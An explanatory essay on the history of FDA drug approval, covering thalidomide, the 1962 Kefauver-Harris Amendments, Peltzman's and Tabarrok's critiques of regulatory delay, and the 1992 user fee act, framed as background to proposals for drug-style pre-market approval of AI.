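# The FDA's record and the dispute over drug-style approval for AI

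## Thalidomide and the 1962 law on proving that drugs work

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has tested the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the results and approved it. This is called pre-market approval, and some people now want it for artificial intelligence. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist often called the "Godfather of AI", asked for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed in December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone deploys the systems it covers. Supporters and opponents of such plans both argue from the history of drug regulation, much of which concerns a law that Congress passed in 1962.

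### The 1938 system

Until 1938 an American company could sell a drug without testing it. In October 1937 one company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of a useful anti-infective drug, after checking only its taste and colour. John Swann, the FDA's historian, describes the case in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and even a basic literature search would have revealed the danger. More than 100 people died. The deaths revived struggling efforts in Congress to reform drug law, which led to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938.

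The political scientist David Seidman, in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* (1977), describes how the new system worked. The maker of a new drug filed an application with the FDA, with evidence that the drug was safe under stated conditions of use. The agency then had sixty days to reject it, on limited grounds. If the agency did nothing, even because a reviewer was busy or inattentive, the application took effect and the company could start selling the drug.

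The act did not allow the FDA to demand evidence that a drug worked. The agency considered effectiveness to some extent anyway, because safety is hard to judge without it. George Larrick, the FDA's commissioner at the time, later testified that applying a dictionary definition of "safety" would have taken insulin off the market. He said the agency had to consider the benefits of lifesaving drugs before it could judge whether their dangers were acceptable.

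The largest gap concerned testing. Companies had to give a drug to people to learn how it affected them, so the act exempted drugs sent to "qualified" investigators for study. Seidman writes that, in practice, neither the FDA nor anyone else supervised these tests. According to Clarke in *50 Years*, an FDA history, companies routinely mailed new drugs to doctors and asked them to try the drugs on patients.

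### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the sedative thalidomide in 1956. It seemed very hard to overdose on, unlike the barbiturates then in use, and it appeared to help with morning sickness. Companies sold it in more than 40 countries. Taken in early pregnancy, it could stop the long bones of the fetus from forming, and children were born with hands growing directly from their shoulders or feet growing from their hips. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

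The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. The agency assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined about a month earlier. Kelsey thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. She also wanted data on long-term toxicity, given how people would use a sedative, and the application had none. She returned it as incomplete before the sixty-day review period ended, and each further request for data gave her another sixty days.

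Early in 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that some thalidomide users had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition in the hands and feet. During the war she had worked on how drugs cross the placenta, and she now asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company went to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but her superiors supported her.

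Kelsey did not know at this point that thalidomide caused birth defects. A paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia first made the connection, independently, in late 1961. Kelsey objected that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, and the delay lasted long enough for the harm to become visible elsewhere. Merrell formally withdrew its application in March 1962. Seidman judges that the country escaped through luck and a degree of courage that no system should rely on.

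The United States only partly escaped thalidomide, because the drug had already reached American patients through the testing exemption. Seidman reports that more than 2.5 million tablets went to 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reportedly pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had obtained the drug from American sources and taken it in the first three months of pregnancy. The FDA had assumed that Merrell was running an ordinary trial with a few dozen clinicians. In *Thalidomide*, a report sent out that August, Arizona congressman Morris Udall (1962) pointed out that the company had broken no law.

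Many accounts give 17 American cases instead of ten. Swann's figures account for the difference, with about ten cases from Merrell's "investigation" and about seven in which the parents had brought the drug from abroad. Both numbers may be too low. Jennifer Vanderbes argues in her 2023 book *Wonder Drug* that thalidomide circulated widely in the United States and injured many more babies than people believed at the time. An undercount is plausible because doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that a drug was experimental, so a mother might never have learned what she had taken. The size of any undercount is much harder to establish.

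### How the bill passed

The bill that became the 1962 law predated the American thalidomide scandal and grew out of concern about drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, and in 1959 he opened hearings on the price of drugs. Wilkening (2019) notes in *The price of pills* that the Federal Trade Commission had published a study of antibiotic manufacture and pricing in 1958. Kefauver's preferred remedy was to change patent law.

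The question of effectiveness arose incidentally, when a former drug company executive who was telling the subcommittee about misleading advertisements added that some of the advertised products did not work. Other examples emerged at the hearings, including an advertisement for a nitroglycerin product that cited a favourable medical journal article about a different form of the drug from the one the company was selling.

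Kefauver introduced his bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not back it. With the bill struggling, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July 1962. Within weeks, President Kennedy warned Americans that they might have the drug in their medicine cabinets. In its Medicine section that October, *Time* attributed the reform to "national shock" rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation.

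The Senate passed the bill on August 23 by 78 votes to none, after setting aside Kefauver's amendment on drug prices. Some later accounts mistakenly give the vote as 78 to 22. The Congressional Record (1962) lists 22 senators as not voting, and colleagues announced that all of them would have voted yes. Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, has the House approving the final text on October 4 by 347 to 0. A similar error gives that vote as 347 to 88. Kennedy signed the bill on October 10.

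### What the 1962 Amendments changed

The law, the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), is usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after Kefauver and its House sponsor, Oren Harris. It changed the requirements for a new drug at several stages, starting before the drug was first tested in people.

The law let the government require companies to submit reports of animal and other laboratory tests before any human trial, and the results had to be good enough to justify the trial. The government could also require every investigator to sign an agreement to supervise his own patients and not to pass the drug on to other doctors. Under these rules, a company distributing an untested sedative to 1,200 practices would at least have had to leave written records.

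Writers often describe this step as permission to begin human trials, and that fits later practice. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* says that a company must first "seek and receive" the FDA's approval. The 1962 text is weaker and mentions only submitting reports. Larrick had explained that August that, under regulations the government was then proposing, a company had to notify the FDA and supply its evidence, and the agency could stop the tests if it disagreed, but the company did not have to wait for an answer. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had held his own hearings on thalidomide, complained that the agency's "silence will give consent", the same default that Congress was about to abolish for drug sales.

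The 1962 law required investigators to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent. It made a large exception for doctors who thought doing so was "not feasible" or against the patient's interests.

People remember the law for requiring the company to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug would do what its label said. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug worked. In a controlled study the investigator compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, to avoid crediting the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Letters from satisfied doctors no longer counted as evidence that a drug worked. The FDA came to read the clause as calling for randomised trials in which neither doctor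 nor patient knows who is getting the drug. The standard is hard to meet in full. One of the agency's statistical consultants told Seidman that none of the tests he examined would pass at the highest level of rigour.

Finally, a new drug needed the agency's explicit approval. The law forbids anyone to ship one across state lines unless an approval is in effect. The government has 180 days either to approve the application or to offer the company a hearing on whether the drug can be approved. This deadline was longer than the old one, and Clarke confirms that an application no longer took effect automatically when it passed. The end of automatic approval turned the 1938 arrangement into true pre-market approval.

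After a drug went on sale, its maker also had to keep records of how it performed and report to the FDA, which could withdraw the approval on new evidence after offering the company a hearing. Only the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who headed the FDA's parent department, or an acting Secretary could suspend an approval immediately because of an imminent hazard to public health. The law barred them from delegating that power to the FDA.

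All of this meant work for both the FDA and the drug companies. Humphrey told the Senate that the FDA had twelve people to review about 365 new drug applications a year, and he doubted that they could do it properly. Seidman quotes figures from the company Parke-Davis, whose submissions grew from 27 pages for a drug in 1938 to 430 pages for one in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. These were very different drugs, and the contraceptive submission dates from the same year as the law, so some of the growth probably had causes other than the law.

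### Did the law answer the disaster?

Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it injured the fetus. That was a failure of safety, whereas the best-known part of the 1962 law concerned effectiveness. This mismatch complicates the familiar account, in which thalidomide showed that drug law was too weak and Congress fixed it.

Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue in "Two Thalidomide Disasters", an article from the winter of 2024–25 that Econlib excerpts, that the FDA already had the power to reject unsafe drugs and could have rejected thalidomide under rules dating from 1938. In their view, Kefauver used the tragedy to pass a bill that had almost nothing to do with it, and the bill caused a second, larger disaster because fewer good drugs reached patients afterwards. Kelsey's conduct supports their claim about the FDA's existing power, since she kept thalidomide off the market using only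 the 1938 law.

But the 1938 law did not protect the women who took thalidomide as an experimental drug, and the critics' account leaves out their children. Seidman draws four lessons from the episode. Companies gave drugs to people before learning what they could from animal tests. Some of the human testing was extremely casual. The evidence that reached the FDA was often weak, and much of it was testimonial. The approval procedure also gave reviewers too little time and too little protection from industry pressure. The Amendments addressed each of these problems through rules on animal tests and investigators, a requirement for controlled studies, and an end to automatic approval. The effectiveness rule also has some bearing on safety, because a reviewer who does not know what a drug achieves cannot judge how much risk is worth taking. Seidman cites an FDA lawyer's remark that thalidomide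 would be on the market if it cured leukaemia.

The critics could fairly reply that not all of this required a new statute. The rules on human testing that Larrick described in August 1962 were regulations, and Humphrey spoke at the time of the FDA tightening its regulations "within existing law". The change most relevant to thalidomide was already under way when the Senate voted, although the statute gave it a firmer legal basis and added the duty to seek consent. On balance, the charge that the law ignored the disaster is wrong, but the critics are right that thalidomide does not justify the law's most famous clause, which required controlled proof of effectiveness for every new drug. That clause needs its own justification, and the obvious one would be that Americans were taking a lot of drugs that did not work.

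In the 1962 law, Congress let drugs with existing applications stay on sale and barred the FDA for two years from withdrawing them for lack of proof that they worked. The agency then began judging these older drugs by the new standard. From 1966 to 1969 the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, studied the evidence for the FDA, and the review covered more than 16,000 therapeutic claims. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products under review effective and 1,051, or about three in ten, not effective. The other 167 were still pending, more than twenty years after the law passed. These figures count every product equally, regardless of how widely it was used.

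## Peltzman's estimate of what the 1962 law cost

The FDA's review of older drugs found ineffective ones for the effectiveness rule to remove, but it did not show what the rule cost. Sam Peltzman, an economist of the Chicago school, which tends to trust markets over regulators, tried to measure the law's benefits and costs in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1973. He concluded that the law had left American drug buyers worse off. *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), by Casey Mulligan, quotes him comparing the net effect to a tax of "something between 5 and 10 percent" on consumers' drug purchases. Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek*, and the Senate soon held hearings on them. Peltzman reached his figure through a series of inferences, and critics have attacked each one.

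### How many drugs went missing

Peltzman had to estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced if Congress had not passed the law. He focused on new chemical entities, drugs whose active compound has never been marketed before. His model assumed that companies supply more of them when demand for drugs grows. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), explain that he measured demand by such things as the number of prescriptions outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to forecast later years, and compared the forecast with the number of drugs that appeared.

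According to Mulligan, Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law cut the number of new chemical entities from 41 a year to 16, a drop of about 60 percent. He also found that the American number fell by 54 percent relative to the British one.

Senator Gaylord Nelson's subcommittee on monopoly held five days of hearings on this and similar criticism in February and March 1973. The FDA told the senators that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. Seidman writes that Peltzman knew this, and that his model showed that the relation between demand and new drugs changed with the law. Wardell and Lasagna report in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that the decline in the late 1950s was mostly in combinations of old drugs and duplicates of existing ones, while new chemical entities fell mainly after 1962.

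A more serious problem is that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole gap between forecast and reality. Grabowski and colleagues object that his model included nothing on the supply side, so anything else that made drugs harder to develop after 1962 would count as an effect of the law. Companies might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Safety testing was becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted the new tests even without the law. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Nelson's subcommittee that companies would have tested fewer venturesome drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

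### Were the missing drugs any good?

The effectiveness rule existed to keep out drugs that did nothing for patients. A fall in the number of new drugs would be welcome if the missing drugs were of this kind, so Peltzman needed to know how many useless drugs doctors had been prescribing.

Peltzman reasoned that a doctor who believes an exaggerated claim will eventually find out. If this happened often before 1962, new drugs should have sold well at first and then less well. He compared the prices and market shares of new and old drugs in the same therapeutic categories, estimated demand for the new ones shortly after launch and again four years later, and found little difference. The result was much the same for drugs introduced after 1962, so new drugs held their sales no better once the FDA was certifying that they worked.

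The test only works if doctors learn from experience. Seidman doubts they learn much without large controlled experiments. If they don't, steady sales could mean either that the drugs worked or that doctors could not tell whether they did. Peltzman had a partial check in the American Medical Association's drug ratings. Drugs the association considered ineffective were more common before 1963, and they lost market share after launch, which suggests doctors learned something. But these drugs made up a somewhat larger share of sales after the law than before it.

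Peltzman also looked at ratings from hospitals and from panels working for state welfare agencies. According to Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), he concluded that at most about 10 percent of new chemical entities introduced before the law were ineffective, and that the proportion stayed roughly the same afterwards. This is far below the three in ten that the FDA found among older drugs, but the FDA's review also covered combinations and duplicates, and it required controlled evidence, which the hospitals and panels may not have done. The law may therefore have removed many ineffective drugs that Peltzman's count of new compounds leaves out.

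The FDA argued at the hearings that Peltzman should have counted "truly important" new drugs instead, and said their number had been fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a statistically significant shift.

Grabowski sets out four such FDA assessments, made between 1971 and 1974, and they differ widely. For 1959, one includes 21 important drugs and another only four. Between 1955–62 and 1963–70, the average number of important drugs a year fell from 14.5 to about nine on the 1971 list, but only from 4.4 to 4.3 on the 1974 list. None of the four lists shows a fall close to 60 percent, so the number of important drugs probably fell less sharply than the total.

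Grabowski still finds the FDA's position hard to reconcile with sales data. If the law had mainly stopped minor drugs, the new drugs that were still approved should have sold better on average. But the average new compound accounted for about 0.1 percent of all prescriptions both before and after the law.

### From missing drugs to dollars

Peltzman measured the law's benefits and costs in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a product and what they did pay. A patient who would pay up to $8 for a drug that costs $5 gets a surplus of $3, and loses it if the drug never reaches the market. If a patient pays $5 for a drug that would be worth only $1 to someone who knew how little it did, the patient loses $4, and a rule that prevents the purchase saves that $4. Economists add up such amounts for all buyers by measuring areas under a demand curve, which shows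 how much people would buy at each price.

In Seidman's summary of the results, the law saved consumers roughly $100 million a year that they would have wasted on ineffective drugs. But it cost them $300–400 million a year because companies introduced fewer drugs and gave doctors less information about them. It cost them about another $50 million a year because the higher cost of bringing out a new drug weakened competition and kept the prices of existing drugs up. The net loss was therefore about $250–350 million a year.

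Peltzman's estimate includes a loss from "less information." He found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, and he attributed this to the law's limits on what companies could claim for them. On this view, doctors missed useful drugs because they had heard too little about them. This assumes that the earlier claims were mostly true, so the argument depends on the sales test described above. Lebergott's point about thalidomide is also a problem here. If doctors who remembered the disaster would have avoided new drugs regardless of the advertising, some of the lost surplus would not be due to the law.

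Nelson objected to any use of sales as a measure of a drug's value. He asked Peltzman whether market demand determined a product's scientific value. Peltzman said no, but argued that a drug with scientific merit ought to sell better than the average drug. Nelson replied by citing a drug that doctors prescribed frequently although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, is sympathetic to Peltzman's conclusion but shares Nelson's doubt, because worthless and even harmful patent medicines have often made a lot of money.

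The senator had a good point, because sales show what doctors believe about a drug, and the 1962 law assumed that doctors were often wrong. But as Seidman notes, if doctors prescribe badly, the government needs to control medical practice, and a system that approves or rejects drugs is poorly designed for that.

Economists also disputed Peltzman's technical work. Two raised questions about it at the hearings, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on his paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the same journal. Gieringer cites the comment among the critiques of Peltzman's method.

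### Disasters against delays

Peltzman's main calculation leaves out safety, so he separately compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major medical advances. Wardell and Lasagna give two of his examples. He estimated that a two-year delay in introducing three early tuberculosis drugs would have cost the United States $2 billion and caused 13,000 deaths. For a hypothetical heart treatment, introduced in 1970, that gradually cut deaths from heart disease by 10 percent over the decade, he put the cost of a two-year delay at $2.5 billion.

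This is much more speculative than the rest of the study. The heart treatment was hypothetical, and nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented. Peltzman seems to have recognised this. Seidman reports that Peltzman thought it safest to conclude that the law had so far neither made drugs significantly safer nor held back any extraordinary advance. He still believed that the procedures were too cautious, and that Americans would probably gain from faster access to major new drugs, even with a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide.

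The FDA's witness said he did not know how to put a dollar value on a human life, or on a child born without arms or legs. Seidman points out that one could still count the deaths and injuries that drugs cause and compare them with those that result from delay. The FDA saw no point in doing so because it denied that regulation had kept any valuable drug off the market. It then asserted, without measuring either, that the benefits of the system far outweighed the risks.

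### The comparison with Britain

Reason, a libertarian magazine, had predicted in an early notice of Peltzman's work that the FDA would reject his premises instead of producing an equally good study of its own. The Nelson hearings went similarly. Nelson repeatedly told Peltzman to name one significant drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson replied that Peltzman therefore had no case.

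Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. The FDA's defenders replied that Americans already had propranolol, a drug of the same type. But some patients with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate propranolol and could take one of the other two. Further side effects of the two drugs emerged after they went on sale in Britain. The FDA also said it knew of no missing drug that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman calls this close to a tautology, because the agency would consider a drug "known" to be safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough to approve it.

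William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, supplied the list that Nelson wanted. He studied the drug lag, in which drugs already sold in one country reach another late or not at all. Britain was a useful comparison because it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Wardell and Lasagna looked at 180 new drugs from 1962–71. By the end of that period, 77 were available only in Britain, 21 only in the United States, and 82 in both. Of those 82, Britain got 43 first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. Britain had 120 "drug-years" of earlier access to the shared drugs, against 59 for the United States.

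The gap was widest for diuretics and drugs for the heart, lungs and digestive system, and there was no clear difference for cancer drugs. Some of the missing drugs were important. Cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks, reached American patients five and a half years after British ones, and the United States was the 56th country to get it. Britain also had a sleeping pill that was much safer in overdose than barbiturates. Wardell and Lasagna estimate that sedatives and sleeping pills killed at least 3,700 Americans in the five years before an equivalent drug arrived, and that wide use of a safer pill could have prevented about a third of those deaths. Their estimate is a rough extrapolation from poisoning reports and New Zealand prescribing figures.

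Earlier access could have harmed British patients. Asthma deaths rose sharply there in the 1960s, and many people blamed overuse of inhalers. Wardell and Lasagna reply that the rise began before the only newer inhaler drug then available had significant sales. Wardell judged that, overall, Britain had gained more from its new drugs than it had lost through side effects. Unlike Peltzman, who wanted to repeal the 1962 amendments, he favoured keeping a regulatory system but releasing drugs earlier and monitoring them more closely afterwards.

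The FDA took this work more seriously than Peltzman's. In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran its Bureau of Drugs, withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. He told a Senate hearing that some drugs available only abroad offered potential gains and that any lag in important drugs was "an inevitable result" of the legal standards, but he still opposed repeal.

Crout may have attributed too much of the lag to the statute. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had been able to block heart drugs. The agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. Wardell testified that matters had improved markedly after the agency reorganised, although the law had not changed. At least part of the lag therefore came from how the FDA applied the law.

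### Britain as a control

Wardell's lists show which drugs Americans lacked, but they do not separate regulation from the other possible causes of the decline in new drugs. Grabowski and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of regulation by using Britain as a control group. British companies should have suffered as well if the decline came from scientists using up the easy discoveries, from better safety tests, or from the fear that followed thalidomide, which British patients had taken. A larger fall in the United States would therefore point to American regulation.

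They counted the new compounds that each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research spending, allowing for the years that development takes.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Drugs were clearly becoming harder to find in both countries, but the American industry had an additional problem. Britain's productivity then fell faster than America's in the early 1970s, after Britain's own effectiveness rule took effect, which is consistent with such rules lowering productivity.

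Grabowski and colleagues next estimated that the 1962 law multiplied the average cost of a new compound by 1.8 to 2.3 over its first decade, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. They assumed that American productivity would have declined at the British rate without the law.

They regard this as a conservative estimate. Britain tightened its own safety rules in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American requirements, so regulation probably caused some of the British decline too. But their British baseline was short, covering only two years before 1962. The study measures drugs per research dollar and does not estimate the total number of drugs lost. It supports Peltzman's claim that the law reduced innovation but undermines his claim that the law explains the whole decline.

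### What later economists uphold

Later research has mostly agreed with Peltzman about the direction of the effect. Gieringer writes that economic studies "have generally concurred" that FDA regulation did some harm to drug development. He cites Steven Wiggins, who used only 1970s data and concluded that regulation had reduced the rate of new drug introductions by 60 percent. James Jondrow had concluded in a 1972 dissertation that the effectiveness rule was worth the expense of the extra testing, but Gieringer objects that Jondrow ignored the losses caused by delay.

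Mulligan, writing almost fifty years after Peltzman, accepts that the number of new drugs fell suddenly after 1962. He thinks Peltzman's greatest challenge was to work out how many of the missing drugs doctors and patients would eventually have judged ineffective. His own study avoids this problem by looking at generics, which are copies of drugs already shown to work. The FDA approved an average of 54 generic applications a month in the two years before May 2017 and 73 a month in the next two. Retail drug prices, adjusted for inflation, rose by 3.7 percent in the first period and fell by 1.5 percent in the second. This supports Peltzman's view that barriers to entry raise prices, but higher prices were the smallest cost in his estimate, and the generic data provide little evidence about the value of drugs that nobody developed.

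Economists who share Peltzman's conclusion may not accept his account of the cause. Mulligan counts Peter Temin of MIT among those who agreed with Peltzman, but Gieringer cites Temin in arguing that the slowdown was partly the industry's voluntary response to public demand for safer drugs after thalidomide.

The size of the loss to consumers is even less certain, because it depends on how much of the decline the law caused and on whether sales are a fair measure of what the missing drugs were worth. An economist who studied the question for a government review panel in the 1970s thought it "impossible on the available evidence to draw firm judgments" about the law's overall effect on consumers. Seidman thought that was perhaps correct.

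## Tabarrok's "invisible graveyard" and the cost of delay

Peltzman counted the cost of the 1962 law mainly in dollars, but Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, is more concerned with deaths and why the FDA would keep causing them. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a blog post that the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted, he writes that the patients who die because the agency held back a useful drug lie in "an invisible graveyard". It is invisible because nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved.

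### Why a regulator might delay too much

The argument borrows two terms from statistics. A regulator makes a Type I error by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, and a Type II error by rejecting or delaying a drug that would have done good. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, Tabarrok and Daniel Klein, another George Mason economist, explain why officials fear the first error more. Suppose a new drug makes a boy called Tommy gravely ill. Television reporters film him in hospital, and people blame the company and the officials who approved the drug. If he instead dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors have probably never heard of the drug, and nobody blames the FDA. Officials who want to protect their careers will therefore demand more evidence, and take longer, than is good for patients.

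Klein and Tabarrok add that Type I errors tend to correct themselves. A bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and medical review, and eventually doctors stop using it. No one complains about a good drug that never goes on sale, so that mistake can last for years.

There is good evidence that blame worked this way in the 1970s. Seidman quotes Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner at the time, as saying that Congress had held so many hearings criticising approvals that the agency could not count them, but that he could not find one in the FDA's history that had "investigated the failure of FDA to approve a new drug". Kelsey had received a medal from President Kennedy for holding up thalidomide.

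Klein and Tabarrok quote an example from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

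Type II errors do sometimes attract attention. Klein and Tabarrok accept that AIDS patients, who were organised and vocal, put some pressure on the FDA. Wardell's comparison with Britain also made part of the graveyard visible by showing which drugs British patients already had. In 1977, after Schmidt had left, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to study how long approvals took. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) found that 13 of 14 important drugs had reached at least one foreign country before the United States. It attributed slow approval partly to intense scrutiny by Congress and consumers, but also to vague FDA guidelines, uneven workloads and incomplete applications from companies.

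Officials also have reasons to approve drugs too readily. Companies lobby them constantly, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that pressure from industry was 1,000 times greater than pressure from consumer groups. Seidman points out that people can cite pressure on an agency to argue either that it protects the public too little or that it protects the public too much. Finding out which error the FDA makes more often requires measuring both.

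### Weighing the two errors

The usual method is to calculate the expected cost of an approval rule, which is the harm from each error multiplied by how likely that error is:

Expected cost = (chance the drug is bad × chance of approving a bad drug × cost of approving it) + (chance the drug is good × chance of rejecting a good drug × cost of rejecting it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all candidate drugs work. With a strict test, a regulator approves 2.5 percent of the bad drugs and rejects 20 percent of the good ones. With a looser test, it approves 12.5 percent of the bad drugs and rejects 5 percent of the good ones. For a deadly disease, approving a bad drug leads to 100 deaths and rejecting a good one leads to 1,000.

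- Strict test: (0.5 × 0.025 × 100) + (0.5 × 0.20 × 1,000) = 101.25 lives
- Looser test: (0.5 × 0.125 × 100) + (0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000) = 31.25 lives

The looser test is much better here. But if the disease is mild and the drug's side effects are dangerous, the two losses might be reversed. The strict test would then result in 22.5 deaths and the looser one in 65.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) made this calculation for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing should have no more than a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the percentage that would lead to the least total harm. They estimated each disease's severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the deaths and disability it caused in 2010. They gave the side effects of a useless drug a severity of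 0.07 for every disease. They also counted the harm to people who take a useless drug during the trial and to everyone else who waits while a larger trial recruits patients.

| Disease | Severity | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

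The usual 2.5 percent threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and too lax for prostate cancer. It is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, but the other five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease, account for about three quarters of all the cases.

Tabarrok takes the study as proof that the FDA is "far too conservative" and says that the errors it makes when it is too lenient are much smaller. These errors are smaller for each disease, but they affect many more patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo are more careful, and call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise the agency as too strict or too lenient without saying how serious the disease is.

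Tabarrok thinks the study still understates the harm caused by caution. It treats the supply of new drugs as fixed, but expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs. It also leaves out what doctors learn after a drug goes on sale and the fact that some patients would accept more risk than others.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that each drug has an even chance of working, which may make caution look worse than it is. If only one in ten worked, their formula would put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at roughly 4 or 5 percent. That is still looser than the usual standard, but much closer to it.

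### Faster review after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charged drug companies fees to help fund FDA reviews. In return, the agency accepted deadlines of six months for drugs it considered novel and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. The average review time fell from 31 months for new drugs approved in 1990–92 to under 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Companies still had to run trials, so these years are evidence about the effect of faster reviews, not of weaker standards of proof.

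In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the law produced a total gain of $14–31 billion for companies and consumers. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the law and later withdrawn as unsafe took at most about 56,000. They called the second figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. In a separate paper, Philipson and Sun estimated a gain of $18–31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6–16.6 billion, a less one-sided result.

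The upper bound may be too low, because it relies on voluntary reports to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States. About 44 percent were fatal, which implies about 39,000 deaths at the low end. If each person who died lost a year and a half of life, the loss from Vioxx alone would exceed the upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs together. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a model, and Vioxx counts against the 1992 law only if a slower review would have caught the problem. Still, the harm from one popular drug could offset much of the gain from years of faster approvals.

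The economist Mary Olson studied safety more directly in *The risk we bear* (2008), which examined serious reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. She adjusted for how widely doctors used each drug, how novel it was and whether it had been sold abroad first. AHRQ reports that a review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions in the drug's first two years and 11 percent more deaths from them. The fees themselves made little difference once she adjusted for review speed.

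Olson's results are evidence against Klein and Tabarrok's claim that the reforms reduced Type II errors without increasing Type I errors. Klein and Tabarrok point out that the FDA withdrew no larger a share of new drugs than before, but a drug can injure more people and still stay on the market. But Olson's results do not show that faster review was a mistake. She counted injuries but not the patients saved by getting drugs sooner, and she says the risks must be weighed against the benefits. The 1992 law probably did more good than harm if Vioxx would have reached the market anyway, but it did make new drugs less safe.

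More recent evidence is mixed. The People's Pharmacy's *Do Quick Approvals Mean More Safety Concerns?* describes a *JAMA* study of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Serious safety concerns later emerged for about a third of them, and were more likely for fast-tracked drugs. Many of these drugs may still have been worth approving.

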